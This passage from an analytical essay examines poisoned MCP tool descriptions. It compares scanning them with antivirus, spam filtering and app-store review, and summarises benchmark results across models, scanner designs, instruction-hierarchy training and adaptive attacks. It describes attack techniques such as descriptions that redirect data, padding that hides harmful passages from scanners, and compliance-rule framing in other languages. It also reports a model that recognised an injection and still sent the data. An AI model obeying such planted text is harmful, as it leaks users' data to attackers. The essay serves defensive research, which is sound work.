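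Other designs use the expensive model only on skills that look suspicious. Truong-Le and colleagues describe SkillSieve, which runs cheap checks on every skill, has a language model examine the suspicious ones, and has several models judge the riskiest. This can cut costs a great deal, but an attack that passes the cheap checks never reaches the later stages. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second recognises 90% of those, the system catches about 86%.

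Another design, Locate-and-Judge, has a model examine only selected passages. An attacker could make the harmful passage look too dull to select, which would have a similar effect to the padding in omnicogg.

Scanners of tool descriptions mostly don't need to save effort this way. The descriptions are short enough for a capable model to read in full, including the parameter names, and a marketplace can reuse the verdict until the text changes. Scanning takes more work when a server sends different text to different users, because each version needs its own scan.

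## Where do the two precedents mislead?

The two precedents mislead most about the target of the attack, which agent developers can change. Antivirus companies couldn't redesign the processor, and spam filter developers couldn't retrain the people who read email. A company that builds agents can train its model to distrust tool descriptions, and it can limit what the agent can do. Most of the other differences are smaller than they look, because malware and spam raised milder versions of the same problems.

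### Models disagree about which descriptions to follow

An analyst who watched a virus run on one PC had a good idea of what it would do on others, because PCs executed the same instructions in the same way. Language models vary much more in how they respond to the same text. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 model settings on poisoned descriptions written for 45 real MCP servers, and counted an attack as successful when the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful instruction in the description. The success rate averaged 36.5%, but ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for one smaller model, Qwen3-8b, from 14.0% to 41.8%.

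The position of the text also mattered. The researchers took attacks from another benchmark, which hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions, where they succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on. They suggest that the model ignored these instructions because they didn't specify when to act. The user's request also matters. In *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), which tested four models, tool poisoning succeeded in 28.3% of runs with simple prompts and 16.8% with compound ones.

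Models don't even agree on which wordings are the most dangerous. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent. The table shows how often three models called a malicious tool when the attacker relied on its description, for four ways of framing it:

| Framing, as labelled in the study | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
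| C2 | 78% | 38% | 62% |
| C4 | 35% | 0% | 72% |
| C7 | 55% | 50% | 12% |
| C8 | 18% | 0% | 32% |

Someone who tested these descriptions only on Claude would have thought C4 and C8 harmless, and someone who tested only on Gemini would have underestimated C7.

But malware and fraudulent email can be selective too. Stuxnet infected many computers, but its makers designed it to damage only sites with particular industrial equipment. A phishing email, which tries to trick people into giving up passwords, fools some readers and not others. Defenders blocked both without proving that they would work on every customer. A metadata scanner can likewise flag a request for a private key whether or not a particular model would obey it.

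Models are also more consistent between runs than one might expect. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* tested each of its 9,720 combinations of model, attack and agent software twice, and 93.5% gave the same result both times. If the same share of attacks had succeeded at random in each run, only about 65% would have matched.

Differences between models are a bigger problem for testers who run an agent and watch what it does than for scanners that read the tool descriptions. A marketplace that tests descriptions on one model can't assume that its verdicts apply to customers who use a different one.

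### Honest descriptions give orders too

A tool description exists to tell a model what to do, so a scanner can't treat instructions as suspicious on their own. The phrase-matching scanner in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* flagged nine harmless descriptions, six of which simply mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to tell the model to use that one instead. Such mentions can make documentation more useful, but the most successful attacks in the study also mentioned a legitimate tool by name.

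Some descriptions are ambiguous even to a careful reader. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose description asks for relevant user context to improve accuracy. The request could be an attempt to collect private information, or a clumsy way to ask which city the user is in.

Antivirus companies faced a similar problem from 1995, when viruses began spreading through macros, small programs stored in Microsoft Word documents to automate routine work. Many offices depended on legitimate macros, which used the same commands as the viruses. Spam filters had the problem too, because a newsletter the recipient asked for can have the same text as an unsolicited advertisement, and only the unsolicited one is spam.

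Defenders in both precedents managed to work without a clear dividing line, but they also eventually found ways to avoid needing one. Spam filters looked at the sender's reputation as well as the words. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet, whether or not a scanner flagged them. Attackers moved to other file types, but they could no longer count on a victim clicking one button to run a macro.

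Microsoft's solution doesn't transfer directly to tool descriptions. Word can disable a macro and still display the document because the program and the text are separate. In a tool description, an explanation of the tool and an instruction to misuse it are both ordinary text, and the agent needs at least some of that text.

A client could instead discard the tool author's description and write its own. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) mentions TRUSTDESC, a system that generates descriptions from a tool's code on the assumption that the code is authoritative and the original description can't be trusted. Spam filters couldn't have rewritten everyone's mail this way. But the method needs the code that actually runs, which a remote server doesn't provide. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code to target the model that reads it.

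### There are few real attacks to learn from

Spam filters had an enormous supply of real examples, but Kraishan's search of MCP servers found no obvious poisoning. Researchers have therefore created their own attacks. For *MCPTox*, language models generated attacks from three templates, and people corrected the results. A classifier trained on these examples might learn the templates and miss an attack that a criminal would write.

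The scarcity of examples is less serious for a scanner built on a general-purpose language model. Such a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about fraud and computer security, so it can recognise a strange request for a private key without thousands of examples of poisoned tools. Antivirus analysts didn't need thousands of examples either, because they could often write a signature from one sample.

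The shortage of real attacks to test on is harder to fix. Spam filter developers could measure performance on last week's mail. Developers of tool scanners can report how many invented attacks their scanner catches, but they have very few real ones to check whether it would work as well in practice.

### Can models learn to distrust tool text?

Some AI models have become much better at handling conflicting instructions. OpenAI uses an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The company's own system messages come first, followed by instructions from the application's developer, the user's requests, and the results of tool calls. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones.

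Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to apply these rules under attack:

1. Give the model a simple task with a high-ranking rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a certain number.
2. Have a second model write a lower-ranking message that tries to make the first one break the rule. The attacking model can test its message, see the result and revise it.
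3. Reward the first model when it keeps the rule.
4. Repeat with new attacks as the first model improves.

The training uses probing to defend the model. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model's answers to ordinary questions became slightly but noticeably worse. They beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training.

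The hierarchy leaves a serious gap in the defense against tool poisoning. Guo and colleagues describe an original version that puts tool definitions in the system message, which has the highest rank, and treats only the results of tool calls as untrusted. A model could therefore follow the hierarchy and still obey a poisoned description.

Moving descriptions to the lowest rank wouldn't fully solve this, since the user's request often doesn't conflict with the malicious instruction. A narrower rule might work better. It would let a description explain how to use its own tool but not direct the agent's use of any other. This would cover Invariant Labs' calculator that redirected emails, but it wouldn't stop a tool that requests more information than it needs.

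Some recent models resist poisoned descriptions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* tested 18 models in July 2026. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. The rates for two older Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, were 12.5% and 14.5%. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 trials (42%), citing the poisoned description, whereas every model in *MCPTox* refused less than 3% of the time.

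Progress depends on the developer, and a newer model isn't automatically safer. In the July test, Amazon's Nova Pro obeyed 49.7% of the attacks, and Mistral Large 3 obeyed 43.7%, about twice the rate of its predecessor. Earlier studies had found that more capable models were often easier to manipulate because they followed instructions more closely. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models carried out the attack in over 89% of cases. The newer Claude results show that greater capability doesn't have to make a model more vulnerable.

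There are several reasons to be cautious about the lowest rates:

- The attacks came from published techniques, which developers may have used in training.
- Resistance was uneven. Instructions in Chinese or German that posed as compliance rules succeeded 66% of the time across the study, while invisible characters never worked.
- Claude Sonnet 5 fell for only ten attacks, but in four of them it correctly identified the prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

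Results also vary widely from test to test. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the poisoned descriptions in *MCPTox* but only 3.6% in the July study, which used different attacks and counted success differently. The July study also didn't check how well models completed their tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely used its tools successfully could have looked safe. In *COPEX* (2026), which covered attacks on several parts of an MCP system, the lowest overall attack success rate was 44.3%, for Claude Opus 4.7. One of those attacks redirected tool calls after they left the model, so training the model could not have prevented it.

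### What happens when the attacker adapts?

The best evidence on adaptive attacks concerns malicious text that agents read during a task, such as an email or a web page. Results may differ for tool descriptions, but an attacker can refine both kinds of text in the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in its system card, the safety report published with a new model. On a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks, an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success.

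Anthropic also used Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan that had learned from the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario, with and without probes, which are extra checks for injected instructions. All three models had reasoning on:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
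|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 almost always withstood the fixed attacks but failed at least once in most scenarios against Shade. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact target and risk being detected if they try repeatedly. An attacker who writes a tool description may be better placed than most, because anyone can practise on popular agents and models.

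In OpenAI's tests, the failure rate also depended on how the attack reached the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat and 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Companies train their employees to recognise phishing, so the people who read spam could also improve somewhat. But a developer can improve a model once for everyone who uses it. Those users also share the model's remaining weaknesses, though, so an attacker who finds wording that works can use it on all of them.

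### Taking away the agent's permissions

A client can also prevent harm without changing the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* describes two agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, that did this by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to load a tool whose name another tool already uses, which blocked 14 of the 45 attack scenarios before the model read anything. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing requests that the attacks needed. Only 4.6% of attacks on it succeeded, and none contacted the attacker's server. AG2 may also have blocked legitimate requests, but the study didn't measure ordinary performance.

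Neither feature was designed to stop tool poisoning. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the other ten setups, and none of the twelve checked descriptions for malicious instructions. The researchers reported such problems to four organisations, and all four declined to treat the problems as vulnerabilities in their software. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft said its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted.

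Deliberate defences can help, but they aren't enough on their own. Jamshidi and colleagues combined checks for changed descriptions, a second language model that reviewed each description, and limits applied while the agent ran. Unsafe tool calls fell from as many as 36% of trials to 15%. The researchers built the tools and attacks themselves, so the rates may differ in a real company.

Operating systems also came to restrict what programs could do, so this approach isn't new. It is harder to apply to an assistant that manages someone's inbox, because the assistant has to read private messages and send new ones, which are the two abilities an attacker wants.

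### Are app stores a better precedent?

Anyone can send an email to any address, but a tool registry can turn away publishers and set rules for what they submit. This makes it more like an app store or a browser's extension store. Scanning looks more promising in those stores, but they still let harmful items through.

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, a 2015 study by Jagpal and colleagues at Google, covers the Chrome Web Store, which distributes extensions, small programs that add features to the Chrome browser. Over three years, Google identified 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. Its review system had a detection rate of 96.5%, and Google removed half of the malicious extensions within 25 minutes of their creation.

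Fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped early detection, but they reached more than 50 million users. About 1% of the total therefore did most of the damage, much as a few hijacked packages accounted for most of the exposure on npm. Even if a tool registry caught 96.5% of attacks, the rest could still do most of the damage if one of them became popular.

Chrome's store also has powers that the official MCP registry lacks. Chrome normally won't install extensions from elsewhere, and Google can disable a malicious extension on computers that already have it. Under the current rules, an extension must include all its code in the package that Google reviews. MCP clients can usually connect to any server whose address the user enters, and a remote server sends its descriptions and results after any review. A registry that applied the Chrome store's ban on fetching code later would exclude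 remote tools altogether.

The comparison works better for a company that controls both the agent and the list of tools it may use. The company could review each tool, keep a fixed copy of its description and block everything else. It would give up some of the openness that made MCP useful, and its employees would have to wait for new tools. An open registry falls between an app store and email, since it can reject a publisher but can't stop that publisher from sending users its server's address.

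### Do language models help attackers or defenders more?

Language models have made attacks easier to write and reword. Defenders also benefit, because a model can closely read every description in a registry, which no team of people would have time to do. The evidence on who gains more is indirect and mixed.

Defenders seem to make more progress against attacks that people copy from each other. The newest Claude models rarely obey known kinds of poisoned tool description, and a developer can generate new attacks for training as easily as an attacker can. OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and used its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders can't use it to find attacks that still work.

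Attackers do better if they can keep trying. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1, the probes reduced successful attempts by 78%, but they reduced the number of scenarios that Shade broke at least once by only 42%. The second figure matters more to a patient attacker, who needs just one success. Scanners fared even worse, missing almost all of the optimised descriptions in *Spoofing the Toolbox*.

An attacker on a tool marketplace has a harder job than either test suggests, because the same text must get past the scanner and then persuade the agent. Making a malicious instruction less obvious to the scanner may also make the agent less likely to follow it. This helps the defender only if the scanner and the agent have different weaknesses. If a marketplace scans with the same model that its customers' agents use, one sentence giving a plausible business reason for sending data elsewhere may fool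 both.

A useful experiment would give attackers and defenders equal budgets and count the descriptions that both get past the scanner and change what the agent does. It should include both weak and strong agents, because a scanner can help much more when the agent obeys half of the attacks than when it obeys one in 250.
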